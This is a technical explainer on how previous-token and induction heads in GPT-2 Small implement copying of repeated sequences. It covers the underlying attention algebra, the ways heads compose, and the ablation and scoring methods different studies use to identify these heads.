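# Previous-token and induction heads in GPT-2 Small

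## Attention heads in GPT-2 Small and the two-head account of copying

GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is the smallest of the four sizes of GPT-2. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported training the family on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. According to NVIDIA's *GPT-2* page, the small version has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Its size and public weights make it well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network runs by studying its weights and activations.

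Copying is one of the behaviours researchers have traced in most detail. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small predicts the second occurrence much better than the first. The usual explanation involves two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. An induction head, in a later layer, uses that record to find the token that followed the current one last time, and raises the predicted probability that it comes next.

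### The model and its residual stream

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, a stack of layers of identical design. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. Numbering starts at 0 for layers and heads, so Head 4.11 is the last head of the fifth layer. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only the 144 attention heads carry information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

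Every position has a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 Small that later work often builds on, describe its starting value as the sum of two embeddings: one vector for the token and one for its position. The model learned both in training. Each head and each MLP then takes the current vector as input and adds its own output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel, in which whatever one component adds stays available to all later ones unless something cancels it. Several messages fit side by side, because a head in GPT-2 Small works with only 64 dimensions and two heads can write in directions that don't overlap. (The model also rescales the vector before each component reads it, a step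 known as layer normalisation. The algebra below leaves it out, and so is slightly idealised.)

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss at each position, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

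### Inside one head

To compute its output at position $i$, a head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. In GPT-2, queries and keys have 64 entries, and the score for each pair of positions is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). A softmax over $j$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one. The head is said to attend to position $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large.

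A third matrix, $W_V$, turns each $x_j$ into a value. The head averages the values using the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to 768 dimensions so that it can be added to the residual stream at $i$.

Elhage and colleagues regrouped these four matrices into two. Apart from the scaling, the score is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, and the output is the sum over $j$ of $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. The head therefore depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, which determines where it attends, and on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what it moves from there. Both matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64.

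One practical use of the split is to run a model once, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring layer normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. The split also means that a head can attend to a position because of one property and copy a different property from it, which induction requires.

### Three ways for heads to combine

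A head in the first layer has only token and position embeddings to work with. Heads in later layers also read what earlier heads have added. For an earlier head $h$ and a later head $h'$, Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, each with its own matrix product:

- **Q-composition:** the output of $h$ changes the queries of $h'$, through $(W_{QK}^{h'})^T W_{OV}^{h}$.
- **K-composition:** the output of $h$ changes the keys of $h'$, through $W_{QK}^{h'} W_{OV}^{h}$.
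- **V-composition:** the output of $h$ changes the values of $h'$, through $W_{OV}^{h'} W_{OV}^{h}$.

Researchers still compare heads by these products, as in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). In V-composition, the simplest case, two successive movements of information amount to a single longer one, as if the model had an extra "virtual" head. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and in general no single head acting on the embeddings could reproduce the resulting attention pattern.

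### A worked example: cat, moon, tax, cat

Suppose the text so far is a start marker followed by "cat moon tax cat". The last column of the table shows scores for the induction head at position 4, which we made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Score from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [start] | nothing of use | 4 |
| 1 | cat | "preceding token: [start]" | 0 |
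| 2 | moon | "preceding token: cat" | 8 |
| 3 | tax | "preceding token: moon" | 0 |
| 4 | cat | "preceding token: tax" | 0 |

The previous-token head acts first. Its queries and keys come from the position embeddings, so it attends one step back whatever the tokens are. At position 2 it attends to position 1, and its OV matrix copies the identity of "cat" into the residual stream at position 2, in directions separate from the embedding of "moon". The vector at position 2 now encodes both the current token, "moon", and the previous token, "cat".

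In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the token "cat". It forms its keys from the directions that the previous-token head wrote in, which is called K-composition. Only the key at position 2 matches the query, so with the invented scores, the softmax puts 98% of the attention there. Position 2 also stores its own token, "moon", and the OV matrix uses this to add a vector that raises that token's logit.

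One step earlier, at "tax", the head had nothing to match because "tax" had not occurred before. If the start marker again scores 4 and the other positions 0, it receives 95% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads in their own models also attend to the first token when there is no match. The value vector there is small, so the head adds very little.

This mechanism does not depend on particular words such as "cat" or "moon". A head of this kind does not need to store which words go together, so it should work equally well on a string of random tokens.

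### Why one layer is ordinarily not enough

A first-layer head at position 4 computes its score for position 2 from two vectors, the one for "cat" at position 4 and the one for "moon" at position 2. If the word at position 1 changes from "cat" to "dog", both vectors and the score stay the same, even though "moon" now follows "dog" and there is no reason to predict it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that induction therefore requires composition, because the score has to depend on the token before the attended one, and an earlier head has to bring that information in.

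One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads in these models as tables of "skip-trigrams", rules by which an earlier token A and the current token B together change the probability of C coming next. Such a head can copy "moon" after "cat" only if the training data made "moon" a plausible successor to "cat". A single head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also promote the incorrect "keep ... in bay". In one case, a single layer comes close to induction. The tokenizer may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split it into "R" and "alph" without the space. A one-layer head can then attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph", but only because the single token " Ralph" contains both the text to match and the text to copy.

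Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved the limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on every sequence of $n$ tokens, the product of its number of heads, width and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

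The proof treats the layer as a way for Alice to send Bob a message. Alice holds $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them but knows only its index. They form a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol of Bob's. Bob's symbol is a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before every other bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A layer that performs induction would output the bit Bob wants at the end. But within a single layer no attention score depends on a token's neighbour, so Alice can condense her half of the sequence into one weighted average and one total per head, and send Bob those. A message that always lets Bob recover his bit must be at least $k$ bits long, so these numbers must hold at least $k$ bits, and the layer must be correspondingly large.

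This bound describes how the required size grows with input length, and it doesn't rule out induction in a one-layer model at GPT-2's scale. Twelve heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers give a product of about 147,000, far above the minimum for 1,024 tokens. Better evidence that real one-layer models lack induction comes from Olsson and colleagues, who trained such models and found that induction heads never formed. They then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at every position with the key at the position before, in a proportion learned during training. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models acquired the improvement that otherwise needs two layers, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. This is a good test of the argument because the change adds only the ingredient that, according to the argument, one-layer models lack.

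### Where the account came from

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published the two-head account in December 2021. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In one two-layer model, they traced induction to K-composition between a previous-token head in the first layer and several heads in the second. They checked this by running the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the second-layer heads still attended to the right positions.

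They later corrected one diagram after finding a bug in the code that measured composition. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. So even in the model where they first described the mechanism, the pair of heads was its minimal version.

In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the earlier one, studied induction heads in 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters. MLPs made it infeasible to read the mechanism from the weights, so they redefined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They also proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, which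 they defined as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. This drop grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, the same period in which induction heads appeared. In small attention-only models, removing the heads eliminated nearly all of the drop. They did no removal experiments on their large models and described that evidence as correlational.

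The 2021 account doesn't automatically apply to GPT-2. Anthropic's models kept position information out of the residual stream, while GPT-2 adds it at the start, which allows a second route to the same behaviour, called Q-composition. In the example, an earlier head could attend from the second "cat" to the first and copy its position, 1. The induction head could then shift that position forward by one in its query and attend to position 2. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two routes, and Olsson and colleagues reported signs of the second in GPT-2 but didn't specify the model size. Experiments on GPT-2 Small itself are therefore needed to show which of its heads fit the account and which route they use.

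Many of those experiments rely on ablation, which means removing a head's contribution and seeing what gets worse. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Olsson and colleagues used a variant that leaves the attention patterns of all later heads unchanged. A previous-token head that acted only through the keys of induction heads would look useless under that variant, because the induction heads would still attend to the right positions.

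Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 Small. They noted that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on a head's average output, which acts like a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. The information this removes depends on the reference set. In their task, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they took the averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. These averages keep the information that there is a name at a given position, but not which name it is or whether it has appeared before. Averages over the original sentences would also have kept the information that a name is repeated, since every one of those sentences repeats a name.

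## Which heads attend to the previous token

The two-head account needs at least one head in GPT-2 Small that attends to the previous token regardless of what the tokens are. Within months of the model's release, researchers found two candidates by visualizing its attention patterns. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, identified Head 2.2 as focusing on the previous token. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, showed Head 4.11 doing the same. Visualizations of a few sentences aren't enough to rank all 144 heads, so later work uses a numerical score.

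### The previous-token score

The previous-token score of a head is its average attention from each position to the one before. For a text of $L$ tokens, numbered from 0, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) writes it as

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} A_{i,i-1}$$

and averages the result over many texts. The sum has $L-1$ terms because position 0 has nothing before it. Here is an invented head reading four tokens, with the entries that count in bold:

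| Attending from | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 1.0 | | | |
| Position 1 | **0.9** | 0.1 | | |
| Position 2 | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.1 | |
| Position 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.0 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.8, but very short texts inflate every head's score. On four tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.36, and a head that attends only to the first token scores 0.33, because the first token is the previous token for position 1. On 200 tokens, the same two heads score about 0.025 and 0.005.

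The choice of text matters too. Vig and Belinkov ran the model on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and measured the share of each head's attention that links grammatically related tokens, such as a verb and its subject. Head 4.11 scored highest, at 0.42, but this alone doesn't show that it tracks grammar. A head that always attends to the previous token would get the same score, because a token in that corpus has a 42% chance of being grammatically related to the one before it.

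Their second measure separates the two explanations. Attention variability is how far a head's attention weights depart, from one sentence to the next, from their average for the same pair of positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Head 4.11 had a variability of 0.004, which made it the most position-driven head in the model. (They computed this over the first ten tokens of each sentence and left out attention to the first token.)

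Wang and colleagues computed the score of all 144 heads on sequences without grammar, each made of 100 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and followed by an exact copy. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 scored highest. The paper presents the scores as a heatmap without numbers, so it shows the order of the top two but not how far ahead they were. The same two heads also stood out in a separate patching experiment to find heads that affect the keys of induction heads.

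### The runners-up

Below these two, there is no obvious cutoff for what counts as a previous-token head. Nearly half the heads in the model, 69 of 144, give more attention on average to the previous token than to a token at any other fixed distance, though most do so only slightly. On ordinary web text, Head 4.11 gives the previous token roughly a hundred times as much attention as a token at any other distance, while Head 3.3 gives it about twice as much. Heads 1.0, 2.4, 3.2 and 3.7 show a similar but messier preference.

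*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* recomputed the scores and found many more heads with this behaviour than Wang and colleagues had labelled. It therefore extended the label to unlabelled heads in the top ten, including Head 5.6. This head is in layer 5, so it can help only the induction heads in layer 6 and above.

The gradual decline also appears in a different language model, in which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found one clear previous-token head and several others with substantial attention one step back. It split the query and key matrices into small components, and one pair of components appeared to contribute to the behaviour across several heads. "Previous-token head" is best read as a name for heads at the top end of a scale, and in GPT-2 Small, head 4.11 is far above the rest.

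### How a head can find "one back"

Nothing in the attention formula makes neighbouring positions special, so a first-layer head has to rely on the position embeddings. Write $e_i$ for the token embedding at position $i$ and $p_i$ for the position embedding. Leaving out layer normalisation, biases and the division by 8, the attention score is then a sum of four terms:

$$p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j$$

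Only the first term is the same for every text. In a pure previous-token head, this term must peak at $j = i-1$ for every $i$, by enough that the other three terms rarely move the highest total score to another position.

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* shows that token embeddings can spread a previous-token head's attention to other positions, even in a simple two-layer model without MLPs. With position embeddings alone as input, the head put all of its attention from position 8 on position 7. With token embeddings alone, it put all of its attention on the start marker. With both, it divided most of its attention between position 7 and the start marker, and positions 6 and 8 received about 0.07 each. There seems to be no equivalent test on GPT-2 Small.

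Attending to the previous token is harder in GPT-2 Small, because its 1,024 position vectors lie along a smooth helix and neighbouring vectors are nearly identical. As an idealisation, suppose the vectors lay on a circle, with one full turn every 100 positions. A QK matrix that rotates the circle by one step would give scores proportional to $\cos(2\pi(i-1-j)/100)$. These scores peak at position $i-1$, as required, but the positions on either side score only 0.2% lower. For the softmax to favour position $i-1$ over $i-2$ by ten to one, their scores must differ by 2.3, so the peak score would have to be above 1,100.

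A smaller scale is enough if the scores are proportional to $\sin(2\pi(j-i)/100)$, which rises steadily through the positions near $i$. Neighbouring scores then differ about thirty times as much, and a scale of 37 gives the same ten-to-one preference. Later positions would score higher still, but the causal mask, the rule that a token can't attend to anything after it, removes them. The current token then has the highest score, so the head needs a way to lower it.

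Head 2.2 works much like this. Before the mask, its scores rise towards later positions but dip sharply at the current one, because the head gives a lower score to any key whose token is the same as the query's. When a word is doubled, as in "had had", the previous token's score also drops, which breaks the previous-token pattern.

### The puzzle of Head 4.11

The weights suggest that position embeddings matter mainly to a few early layers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (a different Wang from the 2022 study), measured how much the directions each head reads from overlap with those the position embeddings occupy, compared with chance. Heads in layers 1 and 2 overlap more than chance would predict, while almost all others, even those in layer 0, overlap less. This fits Heads 1.0 and 2.2, but the sharpest previous-token head, 4.11, is in layer 4.

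The survey is coarse, which is part of the answer. It reports results by layer and pools queries, keys and values, so one head could be an exception. It also maps the channels the weights allow, but can't show which ones the model uses on a given text.

Interventions on the running model are more informative. Averaging the position embeddings in blocks of ten gives ten neighbouring positions the same position vector, yet it barely changes the attention patterns of Heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11. These heads therefore can't be relying on the original embeddings to tell one position from the next.

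The missing precision seems to come from the causal mask. Some early heads attend roughly evenly to every token up to and including the current one. Such a head averages over six tokens at position 5 and seven at position 6, so its output carries information about the current position. By layer 2, the residual stream contains a rebuilt position signal, which is again helical. Its three main directions lie within about ten degrees of the original ones, which may be why the layer 2 heads seem, from their weights, to read the original embeddings.

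Head 2.2 depends on this rebuilt signal, and averaging the signal in blocks of ten just before layer 2 ruins the head's pattern. The same operation just before layer 4 has little effect on Head 4.11. Stopping every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, while leaving the position embeddings unchanged, does disrupt 4.11. Most likely, 4.11 combines approximate information about the previous position that Heads 1.0, 2.2, 3.3 and others have already written into the residual stream, rather than computing that position independently. Its scores before the softmax are consistent with this, since they have a clear peak one position back, while the earlier heads' scores have only a slope and a dip.

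It is less clear exactly what 4.11 matches. If an earlier head had copied information about token $i-1$ to position $i$, the query there could match a nearby position holding that token. This would explain why 4.11 also does worse on doubled tokens, but the interventions don't establish that this happens.

*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* offers some independent support. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features. In the two-layer model, nearly every feature of the previous-token head's queries and keys represented a single position. In 4.11, each feature covered 10 to 20 positions, except for sharp features for positions 0 and 1. The results for 2.2 were similar. The features still reproduced 4.11's attention pattern well. Such broad features would appear if the head gets its precision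 from earlier heads, but also if the SAE was poorly trained. The project lasted two weeks, and varying the SAE's width from 128 to 16,384 features gave no sharper result.

Other heads in GPT-2 Small also get positional information from the mask. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how the model completes a text such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" with "L". The heads in layers 8 to 11 that fetch the right letter need information about which word the acronym has reached. They get it mainly through the mask's effect on attention, and much less from the position embeddings.

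### Looking at a token and passing it on

Attention patterns are enough to show that a head attends to the previous token. For induction, the head must also pass on which token that was. The vector it writes at position $i$ must vary with the token at $i-1$, and some later component must respond to that variation. A head could have a perfect previous-token score and meet neither condition, for example if its OV matrix mapped every token to nearly the same vector.

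*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers and inspected the features that each head contributes to. It classed Head 4.11 as a previous-token head based on all its features, and listed features for particular preceding tokens among the roles of layer 4. The *Experiments* project examined the keys of Head 5.1, an induction head, and found that their features typically mean "I follow X", where X is a token or a group of related tokens. Some earlier head must have supplied that information, but it can't be identified from the keys alone.

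Interventions can show whether a head carries content forward. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran the acronym task on a second text with different earlier words, "The Ego Icy Lender (CK", and copied single heads' outputs from that run into the original one. At the capital letter of the last word, swapping the output of head 4.11, 1.0 or 2.2 lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, so these heads do carry content forward. The effects were small, partly because the model can get the same information from the letters already in the brackets. The experiment also isn't a clean test of copying from the immediately preceding token, because every word in the task takes two tokens, a capital letter and the rest. The previous capital is therefore two tokens back, and its information must have arrived in two hops or through a head whose attention is spread over nearby tokens.

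A more direct intervention changes which token 4.11 attends to. In a text where "turtle" follows "ninja", GPT-2 Small predicts "turtle" after a later "ninja" with 99% probability. Altering 4.11's attention so that "pirate" appears to follow "ninja", and doubling the head's output, makes "pirate" the most likely next word, at 65%. This is hard to explain unless 4.11 passes on the token's identity. Without the doubling, the prediction changes little, presumably because other previous-token heads still send the correct information.

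### Heads that nearly fit the definition

Some heads attend to the previous token mainly within words that the tokenizer has split. In GPT-2's first layer, attention is stronger between tokens that belong together, as well as between tokens that are close. Suppose 30% of the tokens in a text continue a word, and a head gives the previous token 0.9 of its attention in those cases and 0.05 otherwise. Its score is about 0.3 on ordinary text but about 0.05 on random tokens, where neighbours rarely form a word, so comparing the two scores identifies this kind of head. Such a head could still help to repeat a surname split into three tokens, but it would be of little use for repeating a pair of separate words such as "cat moon".

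A single head can attend by both position and token content. In the two-layer model, the *Experiments* project found that the otherwise positional previous-token head had a key feature for word openings such as "scr" and "gr". The best-matching query feature responded to word endings such as "ist" and "er".

Other heads spread their attention over several recent tokens. Vig described Head 1.10 of GPT-2 Small as a kind of context window whose attention fades with distance and depends little on the words. The "look-back-two" head of the two-layer model is a better-measured example. With position embeddings alone, it gives 0.59 of its attention to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the token three back. With tokens included, it behaves more like a weighted average of the last five tokens.

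A head could score 0.28 by putting 28% of its attention on the previous token at every position, or by attending fully to the previous token at 28% of positions and elsewhere at the rest. In the first case, the head's output always mixes information from several tokens, so a later head could recover roughly which tokens came before, but not reliably their order. In the second case, the output carries information from the previous token alone, but only at some positions. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the whole attention pattern.

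The most common complication is attention to the first token. Vig and Belinkov found that it receives 57% of all attention in GPT-2 Small on average, and over 97% in some heads. They treated this as the default for heads with nothing relevant to attend to. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces it to the query bias, a constant vector that the model adds to every query. In layers 4 to 11, the position-related part of the key at the first position points in roughly the same direction as this bias, while at all other positions it tends to point away. The bias therefore favours the first token for every query, and a previous-token head has to outweigh this effect to attend to the previous token.

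A head's previous-token score therefore depends on whether one counts attention to the first token. If a head gives 0.97 of its attention to the first token, 0.02 to the previous token and 0.01 to everything else, its raw score is 0.02. If one discards the first token and rescales, as some analyses do, the score becomes 0.67. The rescaled score describes how the head distributes the attention it doesn't give to the first token. The raw score is a better guide to how much the head can contribute to induction, since a head that puts 2% of its attention on the previous token will usually write little information about that token.

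## Which heads complete repeated sequences

When an exact copy follows a block of random tokens, GPT-2 Small predicts the copy well. Wang tested this with blocks of 128 tokens in the 2026 survey of the model's weights. The average loss was 12.6 nats on the first block, worse than a uniform guess because the model was trained on ordinary text, and 0.2 nats on the copy, which corresponds to a probability of about 80% for the right token. Previous-token heads can't do this alone, because a later head has to find the right token and raise its probability.

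### Two conditions

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

Prefix matching depends on the head's QK matrix and copying depends on its OV matrix, so a head can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a head might attend from the second "cat" in "cat moon tax cat" to "moon" but write a vector unrelated to "moon", so it fails at copying. A head that copies whatever it attends to fails at prefix matching if it always attends to the first token of the text.

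The sequences use random tokens to exclude a simpler kind of head, which attends to any earlier word that would plausibly come next. If a news story mentions London in its first line and later contains the words "flew to", such a head could attend to "London" even if "to" had never come before it. On a repeated passage of ordinary text, this head would often be right and would look like an induction head. Among random tokens, no word is a more plausible successor than any other, so the next token can be predicted only from the order of the first copy.

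Neither condition specifies a mechanism, so a head that meets both may do its matching through K-composition with a previous-token head or in some other way, or it may depend on a match that an earlier head made.

### Measuring prefix matching

Suppose the block has $T$ tokens, at positions 0 to $T-1$, and its copy is at positions $T$ to $2T-1$. The token at position $i$ in the copy first appeared at $i-T$, and its successor was one place further on, at $i-T+1$, or $i-(T-1)$. The induction score is the head's average attention to that position:

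$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=T}^{2T-2} A_{i,\,i-(T-1)}$$

For "cat moon tax cat moon tax", $T$ is 3, so the rule is to go back two positions:

| Position in the copy | Token | Three back ($i-T$) | Two back ($i-(T-1)$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cat | position 0, cat | position 1, moon |
| 4 | moon | position 1, moon | position 2, tax |
| 5 | tax | position 2, tax | position 3, cat |

The last column holds the correct continuation in every row. In the bottom row, the rule points to the start of the second copy, where "cat" followed "tax". The formula above leaves that row out because the text ends at position 5, so there is no next token to predict. A head that gave "moon" 0.9 of its attention from position 3 and "tax" 0.7 from position 4 would score 0.8.

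Short texts inflate this score, as they do the previous-token score. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.23 on these six tokens, but only 0.014 with blocks of 50 tokens and 0.007 with blocks of 100.

Studies of GPT-2 Small use different block lengths, but measure attention to the position one less than the block length back. Wang and colleagues used blocks of 100 tokens and measured attention 99 positions back, while Wang used blocks of 128 and measured it 127 back. The later paper's formula takes the largest value over the second block, but its text describes an average, so it is unclear which was used. The difference could matter, because a head that attended strongly to the right token only once per block would have a high maximum but a low average.

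*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* scores a head slightly differently, by comparing its attention pattern with that of an ideal induction head, which would score 1. The paper also builds its random sequences from 100 common English words instead of the whole vocabulary, which contains many word fragments.

### Measuring copying

To measure copying, Wang and colleagues computed the dot product of the head's output vector at each position with the unembedding vector of the correct next token. Apart from the final layer normalisation, this is the amount the head itself adds to that token's logit.

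Suppose a hypothetical head at the second "cat" puts 0.9 of its attention on "moon". Its OV matrix turns the vector there into one whose dot product with the unembedding vector for "moon" is 5, so attending to "moon" adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the "moon" logit. If the head put only 0.1 of its attention there, it would add 0.5. The measure therefore depends on attention as well as copying, and a head whose OV matrix copies well can still score low.

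The dot product can also overstate a head's effect. Adding the same amount to all 50,257 logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a head could have a large dot product with the right token without making it more likely. Subtracting the head's average dot product over all tokens would correct for this. The dot product also measures only direct effects, so it leaves out any increase in the right logit that occurs only after a later head or MLP has processed the head's output.

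Another way to measure copying uses the weights alone. Multiplying the token embeddings, a head's OV matrix and the unembedding gives a square matrix of how much attending to each token raises the logit of every token. A positive eigenvalue means some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture, which is copying. The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. Eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 would give 4/6, or 0.67, and a head with only positive eigenvalues would score 1.

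Olsson and colleagues found that this score agrees well with their behavioural measure of copying in small attention-only models. It has the advantage of not depending on where the head attends. It is less suitable for GPT-2 Small because it assumes that the head reads raw token embeddings, and by layer 5 the earlier layers have changed the residual stream a good deal.

### Two lists that share two heads

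When Wang and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-2 Small, Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores and among the 20 that contributed most to the next token. The attention result is stronger evidence, because 20 heads are about one in seven of the model's 144, and the contribution ranking uses absolute size, so it can include heads that make the correct token less likely.

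Wang ranked all the heads by induction score alone, over 32 prompts, and took the top five: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. The paper lists them in layer order without scores, so their ranking within the five is unknown. All five are near the middle of the model. This agrees with an early check by Tom Lieberum, whose comment Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Lieberum looked for heads meeting both conditions in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards.

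Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are in the top five in both studies, so the measurements don't conflict. The studies differ in how they labeled heads.

Wang and colleagues began with indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the answer backwards by path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another with its value from a different input while holding other routes fixed. They found that the heads that output "Mary" depend on the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, which steer them away from "John". They then looked for what the S-inhibition heads depend on at the second "John".

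In the indirect object identification task, four heads had a clear effect through the values of the S-inhibition heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attended from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended to "went", the word after the first "John", where an induction head should attend. Wang and colleagues ran the random-token tests afterwards, to check two heads they had already picked out.

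This kind of search can miss a working induction head. Heads 7.2 and 7.10 can't influence two of the four S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, because they are in the same layer. The sentences also repeat only a single name, so a head that needed a longer match would have nothing to respond to. The S-inhibition heads mainly use the position of the first "John", not the word that followed it, so a head that copies well has little advantage. Head 5.1 is early enough to influence all four S-inhibition heads, so why it had no clear effect is an open question.

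The same search also found heads 5.8 and 5.9, which a ranking by attention leaves out. They affect the task through the keys of the S-inhibition heads. At the second "John", 5.8 attends to "went" more than to any other token except the start of the text, but that attention is still below 0.1. Head 5.9 attends to "went" and also to words before the first "John". Wang and colleagues called these "fuzzy" induction heads and kept them because they mattered to the task. Including them, the two studies list seven different heads, two of which appear in both.

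The ranking of all 144 heads is the better guide to which heads complete repeated sequences. It measures that behaviour directly on every head and doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does with the result. However, it doesn't test copying, so that study's evidence that 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10 are individually induction heads is their attention.

### How many there are

Five is the cutoff Wang chose for every model in the study, including one with 1,024 heads. Removing the top five heads from GPT-2 Small leaves part of its copying intact. Olsson and colleagues noted that heads fell on a continuum in their measurements, although some scored far above chance, so any count depends on the cutoff.

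A more elaborate cutoff comes from Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They sort the heads by induction score, plot the scores in order, and draw a straight line from the first point to the last. The elbow is the rank at which the curve lies farthest from that line. They search for it only among the top 20% of heads, and combine it with two fixed thresholds:

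$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\, K_{0.1}),\, K_{0.3}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of heads to keep, and $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3. The formula cuts at the elbow, but it drops any head that doesn't reach 0.1 and keeps every head that scores above 0.3.

In an invented example, a model has 144 heads, and the highest scores are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. The remaining scores decline slowly to 0.

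| Rule | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| Top five | 5 |
| Score above 0.3 | 6 |
| Score above 0.1 | 9 |
| Elbow alone | 12 |
| Combined rule | 9 |

The elbow admits low-scoring heads because the straight line is shallow. The line falls by 0.9 over 143 steps, or about 0.006 per head. On a steadily flattening curve, the elbow comes only where the scores of neighbouring heads differ by less than that. In this example, it would admit a head with a score of 0.03, which is why the 0.1 threshold is needed.

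Using the combined rule, Li and colleagues found 24 induction heads in GPT-2 Small for five of the six datasets on which they fine-tuned the model, and 26 for the sixth, a set of Yelp reviews. That is about a sixth of all the heads, and five times as many as in Wang's list. For the rule to return 24, at least 24 heads must have scored above 0.1 and at most 24 above 0.3. With blocks of 50 tokens, 0.1 is about seven times what evenly spread attention would give, so these heads favour the right token, but some may give it only a tenth of their attention.

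Li and colleagues didn't test copying either. A copying test could shorten their list, because a head may attend to the right token and lower its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 may do this. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers because, in the IOI task, they lower the logits of the names they attend to. On repeated random tokens, they also lower the logit of the correct next token, and the simplest explanation would be that they attend to it. If so, they meet the prefix-matching condition but fail the copying one.

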